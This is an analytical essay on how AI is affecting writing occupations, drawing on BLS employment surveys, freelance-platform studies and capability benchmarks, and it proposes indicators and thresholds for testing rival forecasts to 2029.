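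It is hard to say whether AI has already reached an 80% horizon of eight hours. Second-hand reports suggest that GPT-6 Astra can finish 40-hour tasks half the time. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the reports are right and Astra's ratio is also about a fifth, its 80% horizon would be close to eight hours. But METR's older task set can't measure such a model reliably, and its newer one contains different tasks. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) argues that a forecast date is meaningful only if the target is clearly defined and the observations are comparable over time. The 8-hour forecast has a clearly defined target, but the observations may not be comparable, in which case nobody will be able to say when it came true.

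### Too slow on capability, too fast on jobs?

Many people say that experts underestimate what AI will be able to do, while forecasts of job loss are too high or too early. The evidence that experts underestimate AI's capabilities is good but narrow. AI could write the essay earlier than experts forecast, and by May the time horizon had nearly reached their year-end figure. Researchers' revisions also support this claim, since in eight years they moved their date for machines that can do every task from 2061 to 2042. A revised forecast is weaker evidence than an outcome, because the new date may be wrong too.

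Not every forecast has underestimated the pace of progress. Translation arrived roughly when forecast, and between 2022 and 2023 the researchers pushed back their expected dates for 11 of the 32 repeated tasks. Forecasters who already expected very fast progress have sometimes had to push their dates back too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records that Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project did so during 2025, before bringing their dates forward again in 2026. The typical panellist has been too cautious about software benchmarks and school-level writing, but that does not mean the boldest forecast is always closest.

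There is much less evidence for the second half of the summary. Frey and Osborne didn't forecast how many jobs would disappear, and the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the automation of all occupations too far in the future for their forecast to have proved premature. BLS may even have underestimated losses, since it projected slight growth for technical writers and then started its next edition from a much lower count. The two counts may not be fully comparable, but they don't show that forecasters exaggerated the losses. The overestimates came mostly from readers who inferred a number of lost jobs from a probability about technology.

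There is a reasonable case for expecting AI capabilities sooner than a typical expert forecasts, at least for work that resembles the capability tests. There is no similar record for correcting forecasts of writers' employment, because the well-known surveys cover AGI or all occupations at once.

LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, Portfolio reports, while the public's median forecast is 10%. If AI saved 30% of each assisted hour, the experts' forecast would imply a saving of about 5% of all working time. The saving would presumably be several times larger for people who write all day.

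## What has happened to writing jobs since ChatGPT

The official count of US technical writers fell by 18% between 2024 and 2025, but it had risen by 13% the year before, when ChatGPT was already widely available. Much of both changes probably comes from the way the government counts writers, so the fall alone is not good evidence that AI is replacing them.

### Counting technical writers

BLS starts each edition of its ten-year projections from a count of current jobs. For technical writers, that count was 50,100 in 2023, 56,400 in 2024 and 46,400 in 2025. Most of each count comes from a survey of employers, and BLS adds an estimate of the self-employed. The survey therefore helps explain the swing but isn't independent evidence of it.

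The survey's latest figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and the 2024 figures are from the 2025 edition. The table also includes 2011 figures from an archived edition.

| May | Technical writers | Change in a year | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 45,120 | | $64,610 |
| 2022 | 48,620 | | $79,960 |
| 2023 | 47,970 | −1% | $80,050 |
| 2024 | 55,530 | +16% | $91,670 |
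| 2025 | 45,500 | −18% | $90,390 |

Chance in which workplaces were surveyed is unlikely to explain the fall. The relative standard error, which measures the typical size of such sampling errors as a percentage of the estimate, was 2.0% in 2022 and 2.5% in 2023. If it was still 2.5% in the next two years, the fall of 10,030 jobs was more than five times its own standard error.

The fall is more surprising because of how BLS pools its data. BLS surveys a new panel of workplaces every six months and combines six panels, covering three years, into each estimate, so the estimates for May 2024 and May 2025 share four panels. If BLS simply averaged the panels, the two new ones would need to show about 30,000 fewer technical writers than the two they replaced to produce this fall. BLS's method is more complicated than that, but pooling should still make a real one-year change look smaller. California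 EDD's *OEWS Wages*, a state agency's guide to the survey, says the pooled data are less likely to capture year-to-year changes.

One possible cause is how BLS fills gaps in its survey data. It doesn't contact most workplaces, and about a third of those it does contact don't respond. It models each missing workplace on five to ten similar ones that did respond. Only about one US employee in 3,400 is a technical writer, so a few companies with large documentation teams could noticeably change the national estimate when they enter or leave the sample. An archived version of BLS's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the survey reaches the largest workplaces only once every three years, and that pooling limits its use for tracking changes over time.

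Both years use the same 2018 classification of occupations, so a change in the official definitions can't be the cause. But employers may have changed their own job titles. If a company renames its technical writers "documentation engineers" and reports them with its software staff, they disappear from the count without losing their jobs.

The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. According to O*NET OnLine, BLS expected, from a 2024 base, about 4,500 openings for technical writers a year, with nearly all of them to replace people who leave the occupation. If employers had filled none of them, the count would have dropped by 8%. To account for the rest of the fall, they would also have had to lay off or retitle about 5,500 technical writers in a single year.

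The pay figures also suggest that the 2024 survey covered an unusual mix of employers. Median pay rose 15% that year, far more than most employers would have raised existing staff's pay. But it hardly fell in 2025, so the latest count doesn't simply reflect a return to the earlier mix.

Skipping 2024 and comparing 2025 with 2023 is safer. Over those two years, the survey shows a 5% fall and the projection counts show a 7% fall. If the survey's standard errors were similar in both years, its figures are compatible with anything from a 12% loss to a 2% gain. That range is consistent with a moderate effect of AI but doesn't establish one.

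The pooled data would also be slow to show such an effect. The May 2025 estimate still includes answers from November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employers began cutting documentation staff in early 2025, only the newest of the six panels would fully reflect the cuts.

### Editors, authors and their neighbours

The other writing occupations changed much less in 2025. The table also shows earlier changes from *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. It includes public relations specialists and translators for comparison.

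| Occupation | Change, 2019–24 | Employees, May 2024 | Employees, May 2025 | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | +9% | 55,530 | 45,500 | −18% |
| Editors | −1% | 95,480 | 91,690 | −4% |
| Writers and authors | +4% | 47,800 | 47,940 | 0% |
| Public relations specialists | +15% | 280,590 | 283,380 | +1% |
| Interpreters and translators | −9% | 53,360 | 52,060 | −2% |

Broady and colleagues used Microsoft's Copilot scores, which rate how well an occupation's work suits AI, to check whether high-scoring occupations had already lost jobs. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment grew by 4% in 38 high-scoring occupations and fell by about 1% in 35 low-scoring ones.

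This is evidence against a general collapse, but weak evidence about AI's effect on any one occupation. The period includes the pandemic, and more than half of it came before ChatGPT. The choice of final year also matters a great deal, since adding 2025 turns technical writers' 9% gain since 2019 into a loss of about 11%.

Proofreaders lost a third of their jobs between 2019 and 2024, the largest fall among the text occupations that Broady and colleagues list. AI is a plausible cause, since a chatbot can correct spelling and grammar almost for free, but proofreaders may have been losing work to older software too. Telemarketers and switchboard operators each lost about half of their jobs over the same period, and employers had ways to do without them long before 2022.

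The combined number of technical writers, editors, and writers and authors fell by 13,680 in the year to May 2025. Renaming technical writers "editors" or "content writers" would not have changed this total, so renaming could explain the fall only if the new titles were outside these three occupations.

Pay doesn't give a clear signal either. Mean pay rose by about 5% for both technical writers and editors in the year to May 2025, compared with 2.7% for all occupations. For writers and authors, the mean rose by only 0.4% while median hourly pay rose by 6%. Even a clear rise in average pay wouldn't prove that demand was strong, because a company's average salary also goes up if it stops hiring junior editors and keeps its senior ones.

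The survey's most serious gap is that it excludes the self-employed, who make up most writers and authors. If a freelance copywriter loses the job of writing a shop's product descriptions to a chatbot, the count of 47,940 doesn't change.

### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms record some of this missing work. They keep data on job posts and applications, so researchers can see changes within weeks.

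In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied well over a million job posts on a large international platform from mid-2021 to mid-2023. They compared work that AI could plausibly automate, such as writing and programming, with work it couldn't easily do at the time, such as video and audio editing. Within about eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for the more automatable work had fallen 21% relative to posts for the other work. Writing had the largest relative fall, at about 30%.

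This method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose clients posted 1,000 writing jobs and 500 video-editing jobs per week before ChatGPT, and 630 and 450 afterwards. Video-editing posts fell by 10%, so without ChatGPT, writing posts would presumably have fallen by 10% too, to 900. There were only 630, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a 30% fall from 900.

The method removes anything that affects both kinds of work equally, such as a general drop in the use of freelancers. It is reliable only if both would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT. If clients had ordered unusually large amounts of web content during the pandemic and were now cutting back, the estimate would wrongly include that cut as an effect of ChatGPT.

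A 30% relative fall can also correspond to a larger or smaller fall in the number of posts. In the example, writing posts fell by 37%. If video editing posts had grown by 20% instead, the same estimated effect would have left 840 writing posts, a fall of 16%.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracked individual freelancers on Upwork and compared those in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as copywriting and proofreading, with those in less affected ones. Writers got about 2% fewer jobs per month and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%, which implies that they earned about 3% less per job.

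The two results can differ without contradicting each other because one counts posts in a category, the other counts work per freelancer, and they use different comparison groups. If some writers leave the platform when posts become scarce, those who stay share the remaining jobs and lose less. A writer deciding whether to depend on such a platform should probably consider both results, because the smaller figure omits much of the loss to writers who left.

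Hui and colleagues found no sign that a good record protected freelancers. If anything, the most successful ones lost more. This is evidence against the common advice that skilled writers are safe. A likely explanation is that clients who used to pay extra for a reliably clean draft could now get an adequate one from a chatbot.

Job posts for writers can fall even while demand for text grows. A shop that used to order fifty product descriptions a month from freelancers might now generate two hundred with AI and hire no freelance writers. The employment formula from earlier doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when writers use AI to produce documents more cheaply. When clients use AI without a writer, the additional text creates no work for writers, however elastic demand is.

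Job posts are an imperfect measure even of freelance work. A client who has found a good copywriter may contact her directly next time, so there is one less post but the same amount of work. Another may combine ten small jobs into one large one. But clients did this before ChatGPT, and these habits could explain the results only if they changed suddenly, and mainly among clients who buy writing.

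Both studies cover only the early months after ChatGPT's release, when its writing was much worse than it is now. Later models could have taken over more of the work, but the first clients to switch may have been those with the simplest requests, which would slow further losses. The 30% figure, measured in 2023, is therefore not a reliable basis for estimating later losses.

### Translators as a precedent

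Translators have faced capable software for longer than workers in any other text occupation. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 local labour markets in the United States where people had taken up Google Translate to different degrees. For each additional percentage point of growth in its use, translator employment grew about 0.7 percentage points more slowly.

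Frey and Llanos-Paredes estimate that this kept employers from creating roughly 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. That is more than half the number of interpreters and translators on American payrolls in 2025. Because these jobs never existed, their absence wouldn't show up as layoffs or on a chart of translators' employment.

The same could be happening to technical writers. New software and devices need documentation, so without AI the number of technical writers might have grown. A flat count could therefore still mean that jobs were lost, as they were among translators. To detect that loss, researchers would need some places or companies to have adopted AI for documentation much earlier than others, similar to the variation in Google Translate's use.

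Employment in the survey's category for translators, which includes interpreters, fell about 11% from 2019 to 2025. The decline was probably larger for written translation alone, because demand for interpreters may have held up. Interpreters work with speech in courts and hospitals, where a mistake is hard to correct afterwards.

The translators' experience is more worrying for content writers and copywriters than for technical writers. A translator turns one complete text into another, much as a content writer works from a client's brief, while a technical writer often starts without the facts. But the translators' experience also suggests that an occupation can survive many years of cheap and steadily improving competition.

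### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence about employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow employment by age and occupation. After ChatGPT's release, employment of the youngest workers fell noticeably in occupations with high exposure to AI, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The August 2026 update puts employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers.

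Like the figure for freelance posts, the 19% is a relative gap. If employment in the comparison group had grown by 10%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed jobs fell by 11%. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is a good reason not to apply the 19% to workers of all ages.

Software developers and customer service representatives are the two occupations that stand out. Neither is a writing occupation, but *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, points out that junior office jobs often consist of routine research, analysis and writing. A marketing agency assistant who drafts newsletters does the kind of work that clients stopped ordering from freelancers.

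The gap probably matters less for technical writers. Employers usually want them to have some work experience, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and many start out in a technical field. A fall in hiring at age 23 would therefore affect documentation departments later, through a shortage of people with the right background.

The timing of the decline weakens the case that AI caused it. Hiring of young workers in exposed occupations weakened in 2022, when language models could do little of their work. SIEPR cites two papers that find hiring in these occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022 but before ChatGPT came out in November. Many technology companies had also overhired during the pandemic.

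Remote work is another possible cause. New employees learn more slowly when they rarely sit near experienced colleagues, so a company that works remotely has less reason to hire beginners. Jobs that people can do from home also tend to be jobs that AI can help with, because both involve a computer and little physical work. SIEPR reports new evidence that hiring in these jobs shifted towards experienced workers after the pandemic. Remote work could therefore have made it harder for young editors to find work in 2023, even without AI.

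When Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded by adding controls for such factors, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. This weakens the claim that ChatGPT had an immediate effect but makes a later effect of AI more believable, since by 2024 the models were better and more companies were using them.

Studies of whole workforces mostly find no effect of AI on employment. SIEPR calculates that unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points since 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In Census Bureau data, 5% of companies report any effect of AI on their employment, and as many report gains as losses.

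The most precise result comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked survey answers from about 25,000 workers in eleven occupations, including journalists and marketing professionals, to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect of chatbots on either in any of the occupations, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%.

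Danish chatbot users reported saving little time, so a larger effect would have been surprising. The Danish result is good evidence that early chatbots, used in the ordinary way, didn't put many people out of work. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an employer reorganises documentation around AI.

It also does not contradict the American result for young workers. Beginners are a small share of the workforce, so an average for all ages can stay flat while their employment falls.

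### Layoffs and AI

Company announcements seem to be more direct evidence than any of these statistics. US employers announced 300,749 job cuts in the first four months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (cited by Broady and colleagues). In March, Oracle began layoffs that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 employees, and in May Meta set out plans to cut 10% of its staff while reorganising how it works with AI.

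But such announcements usually give a total, sometimes a division, and rarely an occupation, so a company can close its documentation team without anyone outside learning of it. Businesses that sell documentation software also publish blog posts claiming that particular companies have replaced their technical writers with AI. These businesses profit if employers think they are falling behind, so their claims are weak evidence unless the company concerned has confirmed them.

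Even when a company names AI as the reason for layoffs, it may be hiding a less flattering one. SIEPR notes scepticism among economists and industry leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has accused companies of "AI-washing" their layoffs. Some layoffs reverse excessive hiring during the pandemic. Human resources executives say AI's effects are easier to see in merged roles and unfilled vacancies than in layoffs.

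Writers can also lose their jobs because of AI even if it does none of their work. The Challenger report suggests that AI is taking the funding for some technology jobs rather than replacing the jobs themselves. In a report for S&P Global, Scheid (2025) quotes Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, who thinks companies' huge investments in AI may be displacing hiring. If a software company cuts its documentation team to pay for data centres, AI is in one sense the cause, but the cut isn't evidence of whether AI can write the manuals.

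### How the work is changing

Technical writers who still have jobs describe a large change in their duties. Tom Johnson, who has worked in the field for about 20 years, says in *The Emerging Picture of a Changed Profession* (2026) that he now writes little of the documentation himself. He tells AI what a page should cover, then corrects the result over several rounds.

How he gathers information has changed just as much. He used to ask engineers what a new release would contain, and their answers were often vague. Now he compares the code files from one release with those from the next, which shows him exactly what changed. Product managers sometimes learn what is in a release by reading his notes. He still talks to engineers, but mostly to get their approval.

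This supports the earlier argument that access to code lets AI take over much of the fact-finding in software documentation. But Johnson also describes a failure that access to code alone can't prevent. In one release, engineers had marked a feature as launched and then decided to keep it in preview. The automated notes still listed it as launched. He says small problems like this come up in nearly every release.

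Johnson writes more than 100 sets of release notes a year and has tried to automate the whole process. He failed because early mistakes spoiled every later step, so he had to check each one. Almost none of the technical writers at his workplace have automated a complex process from start to finish. He concludes that AI is augmenting technical writers rather than replacing them.

Johnson's account is good evidence about the work but weaker evidence about the number of jobs. A writer who had lost her job would have a different story, but people who have left the field rarely give talks about it. If Johnson gets through more releases than he used to, his employer may also need fewer writers, even though every release still needs one.

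### Who has lost work because of AI?

The case that ChatGPT has reduced writing work is strongest for freelancers who write short texts to order. Just after its release, job posts for writing fell much further than other posts. Rising interest rates don't easily explain the difference, because they had been rising for eight months already and affected clients who wanted videos as well as those who wanted articles. Cuts at technology companies don't easily explain it either. How much freelance writers have lost since 2023 is uncertain, but they have very likely lost something.

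AI summaries in search engines make later trends in writing jobs harder to interpret. Many websites pay writers from advertising revenue and depend on search engines for readers. Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches that displayed an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Some of this gap may arise because summaries appear more often for simple questions. Still, a website that loses readers has less to spend on articles, whether or not AI could write them well.

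This loss of traffic is an effect of AI, but it depends on how search companies display their results rather than, as in the usual argument, on the quality of AI's drafts. It could therefore get worse even if language models stopped improving. It can't account for the fall in freelance posts in 2023, because Google only introduced these summaries widely in 2024.

A gap between young employees in jobs more exposed to AI and those in less exposed jobs is well established in American data, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it from 2024 onwards. Interest rates and remote work could explain much of the earlier decline. It is less certain that the gap extends to junior writers and editors, because the clearest results are for developers and customer service staff.

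No one has established that AI has caused a loss of technical writing jobs. The technology industry's troubles are a serious alternative explanation for the decline in these jobs between 2023 and 2025. About a quarter of technical writers worked in computer systems design or software publishing in 2023. If those employers alone had cut a third of their writers for reasons unrelated to AI, the national count would have fallen by 8%, more than the actual decline. Scheid reports that hiring in the broader information sector fell by nearly 44% between January 2022 and October 2025.

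None of this rules out an effect of AI on technical writers. The employers most likely to use AI for documentation are the same software companies that have been cutting staff for other reasons, so the national count so far can't distinguish a moderate loss of jobs to AI from no loss.

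## Which indicators would confirm or refute the forecasts

Forecasts about writing jobs are only useful if some future measurement could show them to be wrong. An indicator is good if rival forecasts predict different values for it, somebody publishes it regularly, and people with a stake in the result can't easily influence it. The share of companies that use AI is a poor indicator, because even people who expect writers to keep their jobs expect that share to rise.

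### Three forecasts to the end of 2029

Most of the disagreement about the next three years is between these forecasts:

- Near-complete automation: AI does almost all documentation and commercial writing without a person, and at least 80% of the jobs disappear.
- Fewer workers: people still gather facts, direct the AI and check its work, but AI removes between 10% and 80% of the jobs.
- Little net effect: AI removes less than 10% of the jobs or adds some, because employers adopt it slowly or want more documents.

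The percentages are proposals, chosen to make the forecasts testable.

### Tests of what AI can do

An 80% time horizon for work other than software would be more relevant to writers than METR's chart. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) relays METR's finding that horizons in one of the other fields it has measured were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software. At that ratio, Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes would be two to five minutes. *BRIDGE* (2026) gives a longer horizon of about 40 minutes across several benchmarks, but it uses AI performance on tasks to estimate how long they take people. This is cheaper than timing people, but it could miss tasks that are quick for a person and hard for AI.

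For text-based work, Mertens and colleagues estimate that the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, never exceeded about five minutes up to the third quarter of 2025. This figure understates AI's usefulness for writing because success falls slowly with task length. On their average curve, a model that succeeds at 80% of five-minute tasks also succeeds at about 70% of eight-hour tasks. Raising that 70% to 80% would lengthen the horizon from five minutes to eight hours, almost a hundredfold. They therefore prefer to track the success rate.

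If the horizon keeps doubling every 2.7 months, as in their trend, it would reach eight hours by about February 2027 and 40 hours by that autumn. But their test gives the AI the facts, and a better test for technical writing would require the AI to find them.

Horizon figures also go out of date quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, put the 80% horizon for software at 30 minutes and forecast that projects lasting hours would be feasible by 2027–2028. METR recorded a horizon of over three hours in May.

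The most informative test for technical writers would measure whether AI can keep documentation correct for months while the product changes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extrapolates METR's data to 80% success on month-long software tasks between September 2028 and August 2030, but cautions that reaching that level wouldn't show that AI can maintain the resulting software reliably. It also wouldn't show that AI can maintain documentation reliably.

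Existing research mostly treats documentation upkeep as a series of separate corrections. *DocSync* (2026), for example, defines the task as finding the most probable new text given the old text, the new code and the list of changes. An AI that does this well may still fail to notice that a page needs changing. Suppose 40 product changes a month affect the documentation and an AI agent handles 95% of them correctly. That is an excellent score on separate corrections, but after six months the documentation would have 12 errors unless the agent found and fixed them.

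*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that AI coding agents changed documentation in 41.5% of the cases studied, which is high compared with how often people update the comments in their code. But the study observed no agent checking existing documentation against the code.

The test can't use past human edits as its answer key either. *Does My README File Need To Be Updated?* (2026) examined the introductory pages of software projects and found that many past edits were arbitrary or cosmetic. In one group of flagged cases, 21.5% were necessary updates that the developers had missed, and a test based on past edits would mark an AI wrong for making them.

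A fair test would put an AI agent in sole charge of one product's documentation for six months and technical writers in charge of a similar product's documentation. Experts who didn't know which documentation the AI agent maintained would then compare a random sample of pages with what each product does. The organisers should choose the products after the model's release, so that they can't have been in its training data.

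Expert grading is also the best way to assess shorter pieces of writing. Mertens and colleagues found that experienced workers judged 57.4% of AI answers usable without edits in arts, design, entertainment, sports and media, the job family that includes writers and editors. That figure is an average over old and new models, so the best current ones should do better. Repeating the test on those models with the same tasks and standards would measure the improvement.

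### Freelance work, employment and pay

Freelance postings respond quickly to changes in what clients want. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that content writing fell from 1.84% of Upwork's job posts in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% in the first half of 2026. Professional and business writing fell from 0.51% to 0.41% over the same period.

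Content writing's share of Upwork posts can fall because other work has grown, but total posts would have had to grow by 45% in a year for the number of content-writing posts to stay the same. In the two years before that, total posts fell, and content-writing posts fell more than twice as fast. If the share keeps falling by 31% a year, it will be about 0.4% in the first half of 2029.

Contract length is another indicator. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites research by Teutloff and others that found the sharpest falls in short-term jobs. If long writing contracts started to disappear as quickly, that would suggest AI was replacing more than quick drafts. Upwork and OpenAI have a commercial interest in how people see these trends, so independent researchers should have access to the same data.

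The official count of technical writers is much harder to influence, but it is published slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) usually publishes its wage survey in late March or early April, so the estimates for May 2026 should appear in spring 2027. A government shutdown delayed the last set until 15 May 2026. BLS has confirmed that it will publish its 2026–36 projections in 2027. They will probably appear in late August, since BLS released the current ones on 27 August 2026.

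Each wage-survey estimate combines three years of answers, so the spring 2027 release will still include some from November 2023. The first estimate based entirely on answers from November 2026 onwards will be for May 2029, due in spring 2030. Even that estimate would understate a steep fall. If employment fell in a straight line by 80% between November 2026 and May 2029, a simple average of the six rounds of answers would show a fall of only 40%.

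A different survey is a rough check on the official count. Data USA, a website that compiles public statistics, lists 64,251 technical writers in 2023 and 62,809 in 2024, a fall of 2%. The official wage survey showed a 16% rise over the same period, so the difference adds to the suspicion that the rise was largely an artefact. But Data USA's 2024 count has a margin of error of roughly 10%, so it can only be used to detect large changes.

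Technical writers' median pay rose 24.1% between May 2019 and May 2025, nearly matching the 24.5% rise for the median occupation, according to Wagedex, which republishes official pay data. However, pay is a weak indicator because it can rise while jobs disappear.

Entry-level hiring is harder to track because the wage survey doesn't record workers' ages and the official job openings survey doesn't report openings by occupation. Studies of payroll records are the best alternative, although their clearest results so far are for occupations outside writing.

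In July 2026, California launched a tracker that breaks down unemployment claims by how exposed workers' occupations are to AI, according to the California Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*. It could reveal layoffs early, but it would miss most freelancers and any graduates who never got a first job.

It would also help to know how many correct pages each writer publishes and how often employers refill writing posts they have cut, which only employers can report. Pages per writer have to be compared with the total number of pages, because if both double, the company needs as many writers as before. An anonymous survey of documentation managers would be the best way to collect both figures, since a company that has publicly credited AI for its layoffs may prefer not to mention that it is hiring again.

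### The indicators and their thresholds

The values in the last three columns are proposals, not published standards. They apply at the end of 2029, except for the wage-survey thresholds, which apply to the May 2029 estimates.

| Indicator | Latest value | Next release | Favours near-complete automation | Favours fewer workers | Favours little net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon on non-software work, with AI finding the facts | None; about 5 minutes with the facts supplied (2025) | No date | Over 40 hours | 2 to 40 hours | Under 2 hours |
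| Documentation upkeep over six months | None | No date | AI alone leaves no more errors than writers do | AI matches writers only if they check its work | Checking takes as long as writing |
| Expert-graded text tasks in arts and media, usable without edits | 57% (models up to 2025) | No date | Over 95% | 75% to 95% | Under 75% |
| Content writing's share of Upwork posts | 1.27% (first half of 2026) | No fixed date | Under 0.25% | 0.25% to 1.1% | Over 1.1% |
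| Freelance writers' earnings per job, after inflation | About 3% lower soon after ChatGPT's release | No fixed date | Down by over half | Down 10% to 50% | Down less than 10% |
| Technical writers employed, wage survey | 45,500 (May 2025) | Spring 2027 | Under 30,000 | 30,000 to 41,000 | Over 41,000 |
| Technical writers' pay growth since 2019, compared with the median occupation | 0.4 points lower (May 2025) | Spring 2027 | No clear value | At least 5 points higher or lower | Within 5 points |
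| BLS ten-year projection for technical writers | +1% (2025–35) | 2027, probably August | A fall of over 50% | A fall of 5% to 50% | Growth, or a fall of under 5% |
| Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, compared with peers | 19% lower (August 2026) | No fixed date | Over 50% lower | 10% to 50% lower | Less than 10% lower |
| Correct published pages per writer | No regular figure | No date | Over 5 times today's | Grows faster than total pages | Grows no faster than total pages |
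| Writing posts cut and refilled within a year | No regular figure | No date | Under 5% | 5% to 30% | Over 30% |

The threshold of 30,000 technical writers is only about a third below the latest count because the survey averages data over three years, so an 80% fall in employment would show up as a much smaller one.

Some indicators in the table deserve more weight than others. A score above 95% on expert-graded tasks is necessary for near-complete automation but doesn't prove it, because the test supplies the facts. The upkeep test would best distinguish between the forecasts because it includes noticing what has changed, but nobody has built it yet. Until then, freelance postings are the best early indicator for copywriters and content writers, while the main indicator for technical writers is a slow official count.

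### Suppose the count falls again

Bayes' rule shows how far a new figure should change someone's mind. It multiplies the probability of each forecast before the figure arrives (the prior) by the chance of seeing that figure if the forecast is right (the likelihood), then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

Suppose the May 2026 estimate shows that the number of technical writers has fallen by another 15%, to about 38,700. The example below uses prior probabilities of 10% for near-complete automation, 50% for fewer workers and 40% for little net effect. It assumes that these forecasts imply changes in the May 2026 estimate of −10%, −5% and zero, respectively. The expected falls are modest because the survey covers the previous three years.

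The count would not match these expectations exactly, because it is an estimate. If two successive estimates each have the 2.5% standard error that the Bureau of Labor Statistics gave for 2023, the standard error of the change between them is about 3.5 percentage points (2.5 × √2).

But the typical size of the last three annual changes was about 14 points. Some of that may have been real change, so the example assumes a normally distributed total error of 12 points. This also allows for job cuts unrelated to AI.

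| Forecast | Prior | Chance of a fall between 12.5% and 17.5% | Prior × chance | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-complete automation | 10% | 15% | 1.5% | 14% |
| Fewer workers | 50% | 12% | 6.0% | 56% |
| Little net effect | 40% | 8% | 3.2% | 30% |

The forecast of little net effect becomes ten percentage points less likely but remains quite plausible. A headline about technical writing losing a third of its jobs in two years would be roughly accurate, but it should change the forecasts only modestly.

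With an allowance only for sampling error (3.5 points), the same fall would instead raise the probability of near-complete automation from 10% to about 73% and cut the probability of little net effect to less than 1%. The same method would have made little net effect seem almost certain after the 16% rise in 2024, a year before the count fell by 18%.

Another fall the following year would be weaker evidence than it seems, because successive estimates share two thirds of their responses. A simultaneous fall in Data USA's count, or in long freelance contracts, would be more persuasive because it would come from different data.

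### Misleading signals

Layoff announcements that cite AI are poor evidence for choosing among the three forecasts, even when the companies are sincere, because all three predict many such announcements. One company can cut writers because of AI while another hires them, or the same company can rehire them a year later. Counting announcements will also overestimate job losses, because companies usually don't publicize rehiring.

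Scores on public tests will probably rise under all three forecasts too, because developers can train on the questions, or on very similar ones, and choose which results to publicise. A private test with new tasks avoids much of this, but its tasks still need to resemble the job.

AI-graded results are cheap enough to publish every week, but they may overstate progress. The AI judge for the Remote Labor Index accepted more than twice as many of the newest models' projects as human evaluators did. If a judge becomes more lenient as the work gets more polished, its scores will rise without any improvement that customers would notice.

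Usage counts don't show whose work AI is doing. Chin and colleagues find that content writing accounts for 14.5% of a sample of ChatGPT conversations, more than ten times its share of Upwork posts. Many of these conversations may be about texts that nobody would have paid a writer to produce.

Across 63 kinds of freelance work, those that were more prominent on ChatGPT than on Upwork tended to lose share on Upwork, while the others tended to gain it. But 20 of the 63 did the opposite, including six that gained share despite heavy ChatGPT use. Heavy use is therefore a reason to look at a kind of work more closely, but it doesn't establish job losses.

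### Separate indicators for superintelligence

None of the indicators above measures whether AI is speeding up AI research enough for the improvements to compound. These two do, again with proposed thresholds:

| Indicator | Latest value | Would favour compounding | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of research caused by AI | No sustained doubling at Anthropic (2026) | The pace at least doubles for two years, without faster growth in staff or computing | AI does over half the research work and the pace still hasn't doubled |
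| Progress per unit of compute | Software efficiency roughly triples each year | It grows at least ninefold a year for two years | It grows threefold a year or less while AI does most of the research |

Ninefold growth a year is two triplings, twice the present rate of one. Progress per unit of compute matters because companies also improve their models by buying more chips, and those gains aren't evidence that AI is improving itself.

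It is hard to show that AI caused an acceleration, but pauses like those of 2026 could help. If a company suspends its research agents for safety reasons and progress hardly slows, the agents were contributing little. The company would have to publish its pace of progress before and during the pause, and a two-week pause is probably too short to measure a difference.

Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest more concrete signs. One is an AI that proposes a new approach to the later stages of training and verifies that it works on a fairly large model. Another is an AI discovery that makes initial training much more efficient. Such events would be easier to recognise than a change in a growth rate, but a single discovery could be a one-off. One interviewee also plans around METR's time horizons, but these don't show whether improvements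 compound.

A fall in writing jobs would be only weak evidence that superintelligence is near, because existing models could cause that fall without any further progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. She also thinks writing jobs have a 40% chance of halving by then if superintelligence arrives, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. She should raise her 10% estimate to about 13% if the jobs halve, and lower it to about 9% if they don't.
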